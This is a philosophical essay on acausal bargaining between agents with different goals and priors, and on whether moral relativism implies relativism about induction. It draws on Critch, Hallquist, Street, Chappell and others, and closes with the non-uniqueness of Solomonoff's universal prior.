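The bargaining version of the argument applies to agents who know who they are and care only about their own goals. Suppose a statue-lover wants as many statues as possible, a garden-lover wants as many gardens as possible, and they cannot communicate. Each can make either 2 of what they value or 3 of what the other values.

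The two make 2 statues and 2 gardens if they work for themselves, and 3 of each if they work for each other. But whatever the garden-lover does, the statue-lover gets 2 more statues by making statues than by making gardens, and the garden-lover is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by working for themselves, but if both do so, both end up with less than if they had worked for each other.

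In a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, one contributor argued for an objective morality based on an objectively best way of making decisions. Another suggested he might mean that all sufficiently wise agents implicitly bargain with one another and so pursue the same mixture of everyone's values, and called this plausible but not very likely.

A third participant described how this might work. Each agent knows the values and decision procedures of all the others, and cares about some things the others can affect. Each works out the most efficient bargain, and carries out its part if it reliably predicts that the others will do the same. Someone asked how an agent could add its values to the mixture if its actions already reflect everyone's values. The answer was that the others know its values directly, so they don't have to infer them from its actions.

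A more serious objection was that no bargain can help both agents if one's gain is always the other's loss. An agent that wants a forest to survive has nothing to offer one that only wants it to burn. The participant who had described the bargain replied that he was considering only cases where both agents gain from cooperating. This restriction makes the claim much weaker, since hardly anyone denies that wise agents cooperate when it serves their goals.

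In 2017 the researcher Caspar Oesterheld proposed multiverse-wide cooperation, which requires agents to know less about one another. If the universe is large enough, it contains many agents who reason in similar ways, so one agent's choice is evidence about what the others choose. Let q be the probability that the garden-lover makes statues if the statue-lover makes gardens, and r the probability that he makes them if she makes statues. The statue-lover can expect 3q statues if she makes gardens, and 2 + 3r if she makes statues. Making gardens is better for her if q − r is greater than 2/3.

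This reasoning depends on a disputed theory of choice. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes, so they would accept the reasoning. Causal decision theorists would say that her choice has no influence on his, so she should always make statues. Two agents with the same prior could therefore choose differently if they hold different theories of choice.

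With only two agents, the correlation has to be very strong, but with many agents a weaker one is enough. If a statue-lover's choice to make gardens makes it even slightly more likely that each of a million garden-lovers will make statues, she can expect to gain more than the 2 statues she gives up. But her choice is also evidence about other statue-lovers, and each one who makes gardens means 2 fewer statues for her. If there are equally many of both, she gains only if her choice is more than two thirds as strongly correlated with the garden-lovers' choices as with those of other statue-lovers. This condition is hard to meet, because agents with the same values may well reason more alike than agents with different values.

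### Acausal normalcy

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that distant agents can coordinate by asking which norms agents in general would accept, without having to bargain in pairs or simulate each other. He thought moral philosophers had roughly been doing this already. He called the result "acausal normalcy", because the agents coordinate without causal contact. His main examples were norms about respecting boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home.

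Critch cited a theorem of logic, Payor's lemma, to show that it can be sound to follow a norm because others would follow it for the same reason, though this may seem circular. Let x be the claim that both agents follow a certain norm, and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose the agents' rules guarantee x if they can prove that x is true whenever it is provable. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. Proving x from this assumption takes six steps.

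1. By elementary logic, x implies (□x → x).
2. So □x implies □(□x → x).
3. By the agents' rules, □(□x → x) implies x.
4. So □x implies x.
5. Since step 4 is itself provable, □(□x → x) is true.
6. By the agents' rules, x is true.

The proof works for any norm, so it shows how agents with suitable rules could coordinate, but not which norm they would choose. Critch argued separately that most living things would probably accept norms that protect boundaries, because they need boundaries to exist and function. He did not claim that such norms compel everyone. Humans often break them, and he strongly suspected that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

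One commenter on his proposal and related ones thought that without simulations, an agent could cooperate only with the fairly few agents whose decisions are linked to its own. Another pointed out that a very powerful agent has little to gain from cooperating. This affects the bargain's moral standing as well as its likelihood. If the garden-lovers could make nothing, the statue-lovers would have no reason to make gardens for them, whereas ordinary morality requires people to consider those who have nothing to offer.

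In a later exchange, someone argued that evolved social species would dominate the bargain because the arbitrary goals of other agents would roughly cancel out. A critic replied that a multiverse does not constrain values enough to single out one mixture. He expected separate local groups with their own moral systems, and saw no reason for a single bargain among all agents. Both were guessing which agents exist and how common they are. The bargain depends on that distribution, and therefore on the choice of prior.

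### How the bargain depends on the prior

Suppose there are 100 agents, each either a statue-lover or a garden-lover, with the same abilities as before. Statue-lovers care about the total number of statues, and garden-lovers care about the total number of gardens. The results of four policies depend on how many agents of each kind there are.

| Policy | 50 statue-lovers, 50 garden-lovers | 70 statue-lovers, 30 garden-lovers |
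|---|---|---|
| All work for themselves | 100 statues, 100 gardens | 140 statues, 60 gardens |
| All work for the other kind | 150 statues, 150 gardens | 90 statues, 210 gardens |
| Half the statue-lovers and all the garden-lovers work for the other kind | 200 statues, 75 gardens | 160 statues, 105 gardens |
| All make statues | 250 statues, no gardens | 230 statues, no gardens |

When the two kinds of agent are equal in number, everyone gains if each agent makes what the other kind wants. With 70 statue-lovers, the same policy reduces the number of statues from 140 to 90, so the statue-lovers would refuse. Both kinds would still gain if only half the statue-lovers made gardens and all the other agents made statues.

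An impartial observer would not always choose a bargain. Suppose a statue matters as much to a statue-lover as a garden does to a garden-lover. An observer with a 70% chance of being a statue-lover values making only statues at 0.7 × 230 = 161 and the half-and-half bargain at 0.7 × 160 + 0.3 × 105 = 143.5, so he prefers a world without gardens. The garden-lovers would not agree to that, because they could have 60 gardens by working for themselves.

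Now suppose the two kinds of agent disagree about how common they are. Let p be the proportion of statue-lovers according to the statue-lovers, and p′ the proportion according to the garden-lovers. If a share x of the statue-lovers and a share y of the garden-lovers work for the other kind, the statue-lovers expect to gain when

3(1 − p)y > 2px

and the garden-lovers expect to gain when

3p′x > 2(1 − p′)y

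Values of x and y can satisfy both conditions only if the odds p/(1 − p) are less than 2.25 times the odds p′/(1 − p′). With a common prior and no further evidence, the odds are equal, so there is always a bargain that benefits both kinds. But if the statue-lovers think 70% of agents are statue-lovers and the garden-lovers think only 30% are, the odds differ by a factor of about 5.4, so no bargain appeals to both.

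Even a shared prior may not lead agents to the same choices, because an agent's own tastes are evidence about how common those tastes are. Suppose the prior treats every proportion of statue-lovers as equally likely, and each agent regards itself as a random member of the population. By the rule that gave 5/7 for the barrel of red and white balls, a statue-lover will expect 2/3 of agents to be statue-lovers, and a garden-lover will expect 1/3. Their odds differ by a factor of 4, so they can't agree on a bargain. Updateless agents would instead choose a policy using the original prior, under which both kinds are equally common on average, and each agent would work for the other kind.

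### Why agents with different priors cannot merge into one

Two results in economics show that when agents have different priors and goals, a representative with a single prior and a single utility function generally cannot respect all their unanimous preferences. Respecting those preferences is the minimum the agents should require before agreeing to always do as the representative says.

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied groups that combine their members' beliefs separately from their values. They assumed that the group adopts any probabilities on which all its members agree, and never chooses an option if all its members prefer another. They proved that such a group must always take its probabilities from one particular member. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved a similar result in Savage's theory without assuming that beliefs and values are combined separately. If the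 members' probabilities and utilities are diverse enough, the group can respect unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's preferences, and a stronger unanimity condition rules out even that.

The reason is easiest to see with two agents. Under standard conditions, a representative that respects unanimity has to maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities:

a Σ P_1(s) · U_1(f(s)) + b Σ P_2(s) · U_2(f(s))

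In Savage's notation, with a and b as the weights of the two agents, a unit of the first agent's utility in state s counts for aP_1(s) and a unit of the second's for bP_2(s). Suppose the statue-lover gives a wet summer a probability of 0.8, the garden-lover gives it 0.2, and a and b are equal. A statue counts for four times as much as a garden in a wet summer, but only a quarter as much in a dry one. No single utility function over statues and gardens can produce both ratios. The ratio stays the same in every state only if the agents have the same probabilities or one of them has no weight.

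With a common prior P, the sum becomes Σ P(s) · [aU_1(f(s)) + bU_2(f(s))], which is the expected utility of a single agent who values a mixture of both goals. The two agents can then act as that agent would. But the prior doesn't determine the weights a and b, so the two could share every belief and still disagree about how much each goal should count.

Unanimity also may not deserve so much respect. Suppose the statue-lovers think only 30% of agents are statue-lovers, and the garden-lovers think 70% are. Each kind believes it is in the minority and expects to gain if everyone works for the other kind, but they cannot both be right. If 30% really are statue-lovers, the garden-lovers will end up with 90 gardens instead of 140. Mongin later called this kind of agreement spurious. A representative that ignored it could avoid the impossibility results, but it would need its own prior to decide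 which agents are mistaken.

### Shared goals or shared conduct

A statue-lover who makes gardens as her part of a bargain still wants only statues. If she learned that there were no garden-lovers, she would go back to making 2 statues, whereas an agent who valued statues and gardens equally would go on making 3 gardens. The two behave alike during the bargain only because the statue-lover has acquired a new instrumental goal of making gardens.

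She might go further and adopt the whole mixture of values as a terminal goal so that others would deal with her, which is why Bostrom's agent adopted promise-keeping. Critch also noted that evolution and discussion can turn instrumental values into terminal ones over time. If every agent changed in this way, their terminal goals themselves would converge.

The result would be a compromise that weights each kind of agent's goals by how common that kind is and what it can offer. Agents in another population would reach a different compromise by the same reasoning, so the convergence would not show that anyone's original goal was mistaken. A relativist could accept this. In 1975 the philosopher Gilbert Harman defended relativism by arguing that morality arises from implicit agreements within a group.

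The agents' shared prior does not have to be objectively right, because they could bargain just as successfully with a wrong one. In the example, they can still reach a bargain if their odds differ by a factor of up to 2.25. But the prior affects which policy they agree on. A group that expects equal numbers of both kinds will have everyone work for the other kind, while a group that expects 70% to be statue-lovers will not. If several priors are equally rational, as some critics of the universal prior believe, different groups could rationally settle on different policies, and agents from different groups might find no bargain that both would accept.

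## The argument that relativism about morality implies relativism about induction

A relativist can accept any effect that a shared prior or a bargain might have on agents' goals and still hold that each goal is right only by someone's standards. The parity argument, which doesn't depend on changing her goals, applies a common reason for moral relativism to induction, where most moral relativists believe that some standards are objectively better than others.

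Chris Hallquist, a contributor to LessWrong, stated the argument most plainly in *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013). A commenter had told him she mostly agreed that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind, but wished one could. Hallquist replied that no argument in mathematics or science could do so either, and that this did not threaten their objectivity. The commenter was astonished and insisted that mathematics and science do have universally compelling arguments. Someone else had just reported that an opponent treated the lack of such arguments in ethics as a decisive refutation of moral realism.

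### The argument in steps

The relativist's reasoning has three steps.

1. For any argument in favour of a moral claim, some possible mind would reject it.
2. A claim or rule is objectively correct only if some argument for it would convince every possible mind.
3. So no moral claim is objectively correct.

The objector adds four more.

4. For any argument in favour of Occam's razor, some possible mind would reject it.
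5. By the principle in step 2, Occam's razor is not objectively correct either.
6. But the relativist believes that it is.
7. So she must give up either that belief or the principle.

If the moral relativist gives up the principle in step 2, which we can call the persuasion principle, her conclusion about morality no longer follows. She could instead restrict the principle to morality, but then she needs a reason why universal persuasion should matter there and not in science. Most of the debate is about whether any difference between morality and science provides that reason.

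It is hard to deny that for any argument, some possible mind would reject it. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky imagined a mind that accepts an argument when a certain transistor is at +3 volts. An engineer could add a part that switches the transistor to −3 volts just as the mind is about to accept, whatever the argument is. Yudkowsky also thought that a mind stripped of all its assumptions would be no more open to persuasion than a rock, so it could not be a neutral judge that accepts any good argument.

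Even logic depends on a willingness to use it. Hallquist took his example from Lewis Carroll's dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. The tortoise asks Achilles to imagine someone who accepts "A" and "if A then B" but will not conclude B. Achilles adds the premise that if both statements are true, then B is true. The person can accept that too and still refuse to conclude B. Adding more premises will never help, because the person lacks the habit of drawing conclusions from them.

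### Three ways to learn from red balls

A mind can reject induction without breaking any rule of probability. Suppose three people watch someone draw balls from a barrel, and the first three balls are red.

The first person uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every proportion of red balls as equally likely and gave 5/7 for Yudkowsky's barrel. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that after n red balls in a row, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one is red.

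The second person believes that a monkey filled the barrel and picked each ball independently, with a 1/4 chance of picking red. Under this belief, the colour of one ball is no evidence about the colour of another, so the probability of drawing red stays at 1/4. Yudkowsky took this case from Jaynes and worked through it in *Inductive Bias* (2007).

The third person is a counter-inductive agent. After seeing R red and W white balls, she gives the next ball probability (W + 1)/(R + W + 2) of being red, which is the probability Laplace's rule gives to white.

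| Red balls so far | Laplace's rule | Fixed prior | Counter-inductive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 1/4 | 1/5 |

All three follow Bayes' rule and disagree only because they have different priors. If the second person thought about everything this way, he would never learn anything from evidence.

It can be reasonable to lower the probability of an outcome after seeing it. Suppose someone knows that an urn started with five red and five white balls, and that nobody puts the balls back. After drawing three reds, she should give red a probability of 2/7 on the next draw. Her information about the urn justifies this. The counter-inductive agent lowers her probabilities without such information, and she does the same with sunrises.

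Her rule also makes the order of the balls matter. She gives the sequence red, red, white a probability of 1/8, and red, white, red a probability of 1/6, although both contain two reds and a white. So she can't believe the balls are drawn at random from a barrel with a fixed but unknown proportion of red. She must believe that drawing a colour makes it less likely next time, which is strange but consistent.

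An agent who prefers complexity is harder to describe, because any prior over infinitely many programs must eventually favour shorter ones. But she can still give more weight to the longer hypotheses on a finite list, and the parity argument needs only one possible mind that rejects Occam's razor.

Hallquist accepted that such minds would probably not evolve, or survive for long if someone built them. He found it easier to imagine a mind that copes well with ordinary life but whose view on one question no evidence could change, such as a creationist who could never be persuaded that the Earth is more than a few thousand years old. The thought had once disturbed him, but he came to accept that such a mind is possible and that its existence would be no reason to doubt that the Earth has an objective age. Likewise, he thought that the possibility of minds that would reject every moral argument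 is no reason to doubt that morality is objective.

### Companions in guilt

Philosophers call arguments of this kind "companions in guilt" arguments, a phrase Mackie used in 1977. He thought defenders of objective values would do best to find something respectable that shared the features he objected to.

Cowie and Rowland's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on these arguments, divides them into two claims. The companionship claim is that an argument against morality works equally well against some other subject. The costliness claim is that giving up the other subject would be unacceptable. In the parity argument, the other subject is induction. The companionship claim seems true of the persuasion principle, because Yudkowsky's extra part would block any argument. Giving up induction is also hard to accept for anyone who thinks that geologists have better reasons than creationists.

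Cowie and Rowland point out that arguments of this form usually leave it unclear which premise of the original argument is false. The parity argument makes this clearer. The premises about possible minds are hard to deny, so the persuasion principle is the obvious one to give up.

But the argument only rebuts a case against moral realism and doesn't show that realism is true. In a LessWrong dispute, one participant thought a defender of the argument was claiming that his moral beliefs must be objective because induction is objective without a justification. The defender replied that he had only answered an argument against moral realism. He was a realist because moral truths are central to how he decides what to do, and because some moral inferences seem to him almost as obvious as inductive ones. A relativist who does not share those intuitions has no reason to become a realist.

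The best-known argument of this family, in Terence Cuneo's *The Normative Web* (2007), targets moral error theory rather than relativism. Error theorists object to facts about what people ought to do regardless of what they want. Cuneo answers that reasons for belief also apply regardless of what people want. In an example from Wittwer's *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, someone who has seen the statistics on human lifespans ought to believe that she will die before her 120th birthday, however much she would like to live longer. Cuneo argues that if such facts about what one ought to believe cannot exist, then either there is a reason to believe the error theory, which contradicts the theory, or there is no reason to believe anything, including the theory itself.

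In 2014 Christopher Cowie objected that this shows a difference between the two subjects. A theory that denies all reasons for belief undermines itself, while a theory that denies only moral reasons does not. Wittwer sides with the critics who replied that the two subjects need to share only the feature that made morality look suspicious, not the grounds for believing in them.

The argument that relativism defeats itself is even less help to a relativist who wants to protect Occam's razor. Anyone who argues must rely on some standards of reasoning, but those standards need not include Occam's razor. For example, two counter-inductive agents could argue about which run of red balls is most likely to end soon without either of them accepting it.

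### Whether belief has a built-in aim

In 2025 the philosopher Richard Chappell pressed a relativist on this point in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. The relativist had claimed that all reasons, including reasons for belief, depend on goals. On this account, belief has its own goal, to represent the world accurately, so asking what one should expect already means asking what would be accurate. The account gives morality no such goal, so one can't say whether something is wrong until someone supplies a standard.

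Chappell replied that people could also disagree about the purpose of forming beliefs. This reply seems weak, because an attitude that someone adopts for comfort, regardless of the evidence, is hardly a belief. The relativist can say that anyone who has beliefs already aims at truth.

His other reply was stronger. Aiming at the truth doesn't determine how to reason, just as aiming at the good doesn't determine what is good. The three people watching the barrel all want to be right about the next ball, but that doesn't settle whether they should answer 4/5, 1/4 or 1/5.

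We also can't tell which of them was reasonable by seeing whose predictions come true. Chappell imagined people who project "grue" rather than "green", and so expect emeralds discovered after 2030 to be blue. Even if those emeralds do turn out to be blue, it would still have been unreasonable to expect this in 2025. The aim of accuracy can't explain why the less accurate prediction, that they would be green, was more reasonable.

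The relativist called this a highly effective reply and accepted that "reasonable" is relative to a goal for beliefs too. The relativist saw one remaining difference, which was that the goal of accuracy feels absolute because nearly everyone shares it. But the counter-inductive agent also shares that goal, and the relativist still needs a standard by which she reasons badly.

Chappell had made a similar case in *Non-Normative Epistemology?* (2014). He argued that someone who thinks no standard of reasoning is objectively better than another has no reason to think her own is more likely to lead to the truth. In the comments, the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested that the way the world is might give her one. If some properties are more natural than others, predictions that use them may be more likely to come true, without any further fact about how people ought to reason.

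Chappell asked what "more likely" could mean if the predictions then failed, and thought it could only mean that they had been reasonable to expect. Sepielli offered an alternative, that calling something likely expresses the speaker's confidence rather than reporting a fact about what is reasonable. A moral relativist could adopt this view of probability. But it would make induction more like morality, since many philosophers think that moral judgments also express attitudes.

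### Induction's track record

Induction has worked well so far, and perhaps no moral standard has a comparable record, but this won't persuade a counter-inductive agent. She agrees that induction has worked and concludes that it is about to stop. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Yudkowsky described such minds answering "Because it's never worked for us before!" when asked why they keep using priors that always fail.

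The defender of Occam's razor is also reasoning in a circle. *A Priori* makes this point about the argument that the razor will keep working because it has worked in the past. The hypothesis that the razor works until midnight and then fails fits the past equally well. We reject that hypothesis because it is more complicated, which assumes the razor we are trying to defend.

The two circles differ in how each agent should respond to her method's track record. An inductive agent whose method keeps failing has a reason, by her own standards, to look for a better one. A counter-inductive agent who applies her method to itself trusts it when it has failed and doubts it when it has succeeded, so by her own standards she should give it up in just those worlds where it works.

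The rules for the barrel also differ over the long run. The counter-inductive rule makes red less likely the larger its share of past draws, so an agent who uses it must assign probability 1 to the proportion of red balls approaching one half. If she is right, the probability that Laplace's rule gives to red also approaches one half, matching hers. But if the barrel supplies 90% red balls at random, the probability from Laplace's rule approaches 0.9 while hers approaches 0.1. So the inductive agent eventually predicts well in the world the counter-inductive agent expects, but not vice versa.

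This comparison may impress even a counter-inductive agent, because she can use her own prior to check the half that concerns her own world. But it does not work against every similar agent. One who is certain that the balls will be red until noon and white afterwards has no reason to worry about any observation made in the morning. And a relativist who thinks the comparison makes Laplace's rule objectively better has given up the persuasion principle, because she no longer requires an argument to persuade every possible mind.

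Yudkowsky defended induction without claiming that his defence avoided circularity. He thought that people can examine their assumptions only with the minds they have, and should do so as rigorously as they can. When he examined his own brain, he found an account of how it could have become fairly reliable, since natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains that expected the opposite of what experience suggested. He contrasted this with a sheet of paper on which someone has written that everything on it is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Nothing about the paper explains how the writer could have found out the atom's mass.

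Moral reflection also has to start from the moral views that people already have. Morality may differ from induction in where those starting views came from. Natural selection favoured accurate beliefs about predators because accuracy kept our ancestors alive. It favoured beliefs about duties to relatives because acting on them helped families survive, whether or not the beliefs were true. This gives a relativist a new argument, based on how moral beliefs arose rather than on whom they fail to persuade.

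### Counting only sane minds

Some of Hallquist's readers thought he had addressed the wrong worry. One commenter distinguished an argument that could convince even a rock, which nobody expects on any subject, from one that could convince any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. The commenter argued that all sane minds would eventually accept quantum mechanics, but that an agent that wants only paperclips could be perfectly sane and never come to value beauty or justice.

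A relativist could therefore weaken the persuasion principle, so that a claim is objective only if some argument for it would convince every sane mind. Another participant asked what "sane" meant. If it means following modus ponens (inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B") and having an inductive prior, then sane minds accept induction by definition. A moral realist could just as easily define sanity to include caring about other people.

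A third commenter proposed a more neutral definition, on which a sane mind tends to draw true conclusions from many different bodies of evidence. This definition doesn't include modus ponens. Our only reason to think sane minds use it is that we think it leads to truth. But someone asked whether the paperclip agent, which draws no true conclusions about morality, should count as insane. To say no, the relativist has to assume there are no moral truths to miss, which is what she was trying to prove.

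The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins suggests a definition of sanity that mentions neither morality nor induction, but the definition does not single out agents who reason inductively. Agents would count as sane if none of them rules out what another thinks possible, and such agents come to agree as they share more evidence. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0 to a proportion of exactly one half, and the counter-inductive rule gives it a probability of 1. The definition therefore puts agents who follow these rules in separate groups, without determining which group is sane.

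### Knowing what is moral and not caring

According to another comment on *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, the paperclip agent knows what is moral but doesn't care, whereas a creationist is wrong about the age of the Earth. On this view, moral arguments may convince every intelligent mind without changing what it does. Hallquist himself wondered whether some people who said they were bothered by the lack of universally compelling arguments were really bothered by the orthogonality thesis.

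This helps the relativist less than it first seems to. If the agent knows an objective moral truth, then there is one, and relativism is false. The agent's indifference would show only that knowing that truth does not give everyone the same goals.

"Knowing what is moral" could also mean being able to predict what humans will approve of, which is roughly how the commenter who defended the claim explained it. But a counter-inductive agent could know what is reasonable in that sense. She might predict exactly which hypotheses human scientists will prefer and still expect the opposite of what they expect.

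The agents may also mean different things by the same word. One of Hallquist's readers imagined a world where all humans speak one language, which they call "the Language". Aliens then arrive who communicate by different sounds, and philosophers debate whether the aliens have the Language. The answer depends on whether the word refers to one particular language or to languages in general. "Morality" may be ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean our values or values of any kind.

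Dogramaci (2021) uses this idea to defend moral realism in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?* Arguments for relativism often ask us to imagine creatures who evolved differently and approve of killing their infants. Dogramaci points out that these creatures disagree with us only if they have our concept of wrongness. If they have another concept, which applies to different acts, their judgments and ours may both be true.

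Dogramaci considers a theory of meaning on which, within certain limits, people have the beliefs that would make them right as often as possible. Harman and the philosopher Sharon Street thought this theory leads to relativism. Dogramaci argues that it leaves realism intact, because what our word "wrong" applies to does not depend on how distant creatures use their word "wrong".

If he is right, the first step of the relativist's argument is less secure than it looked, since a mind that seems to reject a moral claim may be rejecting something else. But an agent who has both concepts still has to choose which to act on. Cowie and Rowland describe a similar problem that Justin Clarke-Doane raises for the view that rival moral theories could all be true, each of its own concepts. Even if they were, he thinks, we would still have to ask what to do, whereas in mathematics nothing important remains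 open once we know which theorems follow from which axioms. Ramon Das replies that the question of what to believe remains open in the same way. In the barrel example, someone could likewise grant that 4/5 is the inductive probability and 1/5 the counter-inductive one, and still wonder which colour to bet on.

### Whether moral facts explain anything

Harman gave a more direct reason in 1977 for treating science and morality differently. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and concludes that a proton has passed. If she is right, the proton helps explain why she saw the trail. Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and judges that this is wrong. His upbringing and psychology are enough to explain his judgment, whether or not the act is objectively wrong. So observations can support claims about protons in a way they do not seem to support moral claims.

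Physics and ethics do differ in this way, but a moral principle should be compared with a principle about belief, such as the rule that one ought to prefer simpler hypotheses, rather than with a claim about protons. Street argued in 2009 that natural selection explains our trust in induction without appealing to any such rule. Creatures that expected patterns to continue survived because the patterns did continue. Saying that those creatures also grasped a fact about what they had reason to believe adds nothing to the explanation.

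Wittwer doubts that the parallel holds. The usual argument against moral facts adds to Harman's observation the premise that we should not believe in things our best explanations can do without, which is a form of Occam's razor. Someone who uses this premise against moral facts is at least consistent, but if she uses it against facts about what we ought to believe, she relies on one such fact to conclude that she should not believe in any. Wittwer concludes that nobody can rationally accept the argument against facts about what we ought to believe, so those facts are not open to the same objection as moral facts.

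This is a good answer to anyone who uses the counterpart about induction to refute the moral argument, but it leaves the relativist with something to explain. If we can accept a fact that explains nothing, then explaining observations is not the only test. The relativist might say that facts about what to believe pass another test, because nobody can reason without relying on them. But a moral realist may then ask whether moral facts are similarly indispensable.

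The philosopher David Enoch argued in 2011 that they are. People cannot avoid deliberating about what to do, and he thought that to deliberate is to try to find an answer that is better than the alternatives, not just to pick one. If deliberation requires such answers, he argued, we are entitled to believe they exist for the same kind of reason that we are entitled to believe in protons, which our explanations require.

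A relativist can question whether deliberation needs objective answers. In one LessWrong exchange, a participant asked what should happen to Charlie if Albert thinks Charlie has committed a terrible sin and Brenda thinks he has done something harmless. Charlie cannot be both in jail and free. The relativist answered that people would act on their own values, try to persuade others and argue for laws they approved of. His opponent objected that this explains how punishment happens but does not justify it.

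The relativist's description seems accurate as far as it goes, and it suggests that people could deliberate without assuming an objective answer. But one could describe prediction the same way. Three people with different priors could each bet on the next ball by their own standards, without assuming that any of them is objectively right. If Enoch's argument fails because deliberation doesn't need objective standards, it is not clear why reasoning would need them.

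According to Cowie and Rowland, the error theorist Richard Joyce also argues that morality, unlike rules for belief, is connected to free will and to what people deserve. He finds it more troubling to defer to someone else about morality than about other subjects. Cowie and Rowland reply that error theorists have yet to show that morality could not exist without such features.

### Relativism about both

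A relativist can also accept the parity and apply her relativism to induction. Street comes close to this position. As Wittwer explains, she accepts that there are reasons for belief but thinks they depend on the minds of those who have them. Dai's suggestion that a prior represents what one cares about leads to a similar view.

This is less extreme than it sounds, because relativism about standards of reasoning does not imply relativism about the world. The next ball will be red or white whatever anyone thinks. The relativist can expect it to be red, bet on red and say that the counter-inductive agent will probably lose. She only denies that there is a fact, independent of all standards, about which of them is reasonable.

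Cuneo's dilemma also threatens the relativist less than it threatens an error theorist. If someone asks whether there is a reason to believe her theory, she can say, without contradicting it, that there is one by her own standards and probably by those of the person asking.

Chappell's objection in *Non-Normative Epistemology?* is more serious. He was writing about people who deny all objective norms, but the point applies to her too. If she thinks the counter-inductive standard is no worse than her own, her loyalty to her own seems arbitrary. Chappell pointed out in the comments that other standards support themselves just as well. Some of them imply that people with our experiences ought to believe they are brains in vats that came into existence a minute ago with false memories. One commenter, arguing as someone who denies objective norms would, answered that everyone has to start by trusting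 their own faculties, and that evolution explains why those faculties are fairly reliable.

The relativist cannot show that the rival standards are objectively worse. The realist has to start from the same human standards as the relativist and cannot persuade anyone who holds the rival ones either, but can call the rival standards mistaken and not just different. That matters to people who think there is a real question here. In the 2025 debate, Chappell said he cared most about the disagreement over which standards are really warranted. His opponent did not understand what could make one standard "really" warranted, apart from some further standard.

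Relativism about both morality and induction therefore seems consistent, but most moral relativists don't hold it. Many of them are relativists because they think science has objective standards and morality doesn't, and accepting the parity means giving up that contrast.

### Coherent eccentrics and the convergence of desires

In 2009 Street asked whether some goals might be irrational even for a person who makes no mistakes about the world. She described "ideally coherent eccentrics", who have consistent desires and pursue them efficiently. They include a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and a Caligula who wants only to make others suffer. She argued that they would have reason to act as they do, and that we resist this conclusion partly because we do not imagine them in enough detail. These eccentrics correspond to counter-inductive agents, whose beliefs are consistent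 but badly violate our standards of reasoning.

Whether the man's preference in Parfit's example seems irrational can depend on the details. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post by Chappell, Street pointed out that the example can be interpreted in more than one way. The man's preferences might change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. His earlier and later preferences would then conflict, and one could criticise him for inconsistency without judging what he should want. For his preferences to be coherent, he must be content with his choice even during the operation. It is then less obvious that he is in agony in the ordinary sense, or that his preference is irrational.

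In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith took the opposite view, that all fully rational people would want the same things to happen in any given circumstances. A fully rational person, in his account, has all the relevant information and has worked her desires into a coherent, unified whole. Smith held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He accepted that if fully rational people would not want the same things, there are no reasons of the kind that morality claims to provide. He took some encouragement from the fact that moral arguments often bring people closer to agreement.

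David Sobel replied in 1999, in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?*, that Smith had not given good grounds for expecting this convergence. The eccentrics show why such grounds are hard to find. Suppose Caligula has a few sympathetic feelings that conflict with his main goal. He can make his desires more coherent by getting rid of his sympathy, while a kind person with occasional cruel impulses can do so by getting rid of the cruelty. Their desires would then be further apart than before. The agreement that moral arguments produce among humans is weak evidence about such cases, because most humans start with similar desires.

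Coherence does not bring beliefs together either. The three people at the barrel are all coherent, and after three red balls they disagree more than they did at the start. When beliefs converge, it is because people share evidence and have priors that let them learn from it in similar ways. Nobody has found anything that makes desires converge like this. Caligula and the kind person can agree about exactly how much a victim is suffering, but that fact makes the kind person want to stop and Caligula want to continue.

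This is probably the best difference a relativist can cite for treating the two subjects differently. It makes moral disagreement harder to resolve, at least among people who already learn from experience in the same way. But it does not show that their way of learning is objectively right. Someone who uses Laplace's rule and someone who uses the counter-inductive rule see the same balls, and if nine in ten continue to be red, the first will go on giving red a probability of about 0.9 and the second about 0.1.

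## Whether the universal prior is unique

If there were a single mathematically correct prior, people who expect the sun to rise could call the counter-inductive agent objectively mistaken. Solomonoff's prior is the leading candidate, but it is a family of priors, one for each of infinitely many reference machines. Its supporters need to show either that the differences between these priors don't matter or that one machine is the right one.

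### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of the string x, or the length of its shortest program, on machines U and V. The invariance theorem states that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every x, where c depends on the two machines but not on x. The proof relies on compilers, which are instructions that make one machine run another's programs. Since U is universal, some string of bits makes it treat everything that follows as V would. If we put this compiler in front of V's shortest program for x, U will print x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the compiler. The same is true in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer compiler.

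The fixed number of bits, c, hardly matters when the record of observations is long enough, but the theorem sets no limit on how large c can be. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), took a string of a million coin tosses, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about 2^−1,000,000, and described a second machine that prints this string whenever its input is a single 0. If the input starts with a 1, the second machine ignores that digit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, because it can run any program with a 1 placed in front, but it gives the string a probability of more than 1/2.

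A change of c bits in a program's length changes its weight by a factor of 2^c. The odds between two hypotheses can change more, because one program may get shorter while the other gets longer. The odds can change by at most a factor of 2 to the power of the two compilers' combined length.

### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past observations alone do not determine what to predict. In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and first found before 2030, or if it is blue and not found before then. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first found from 2030 on.

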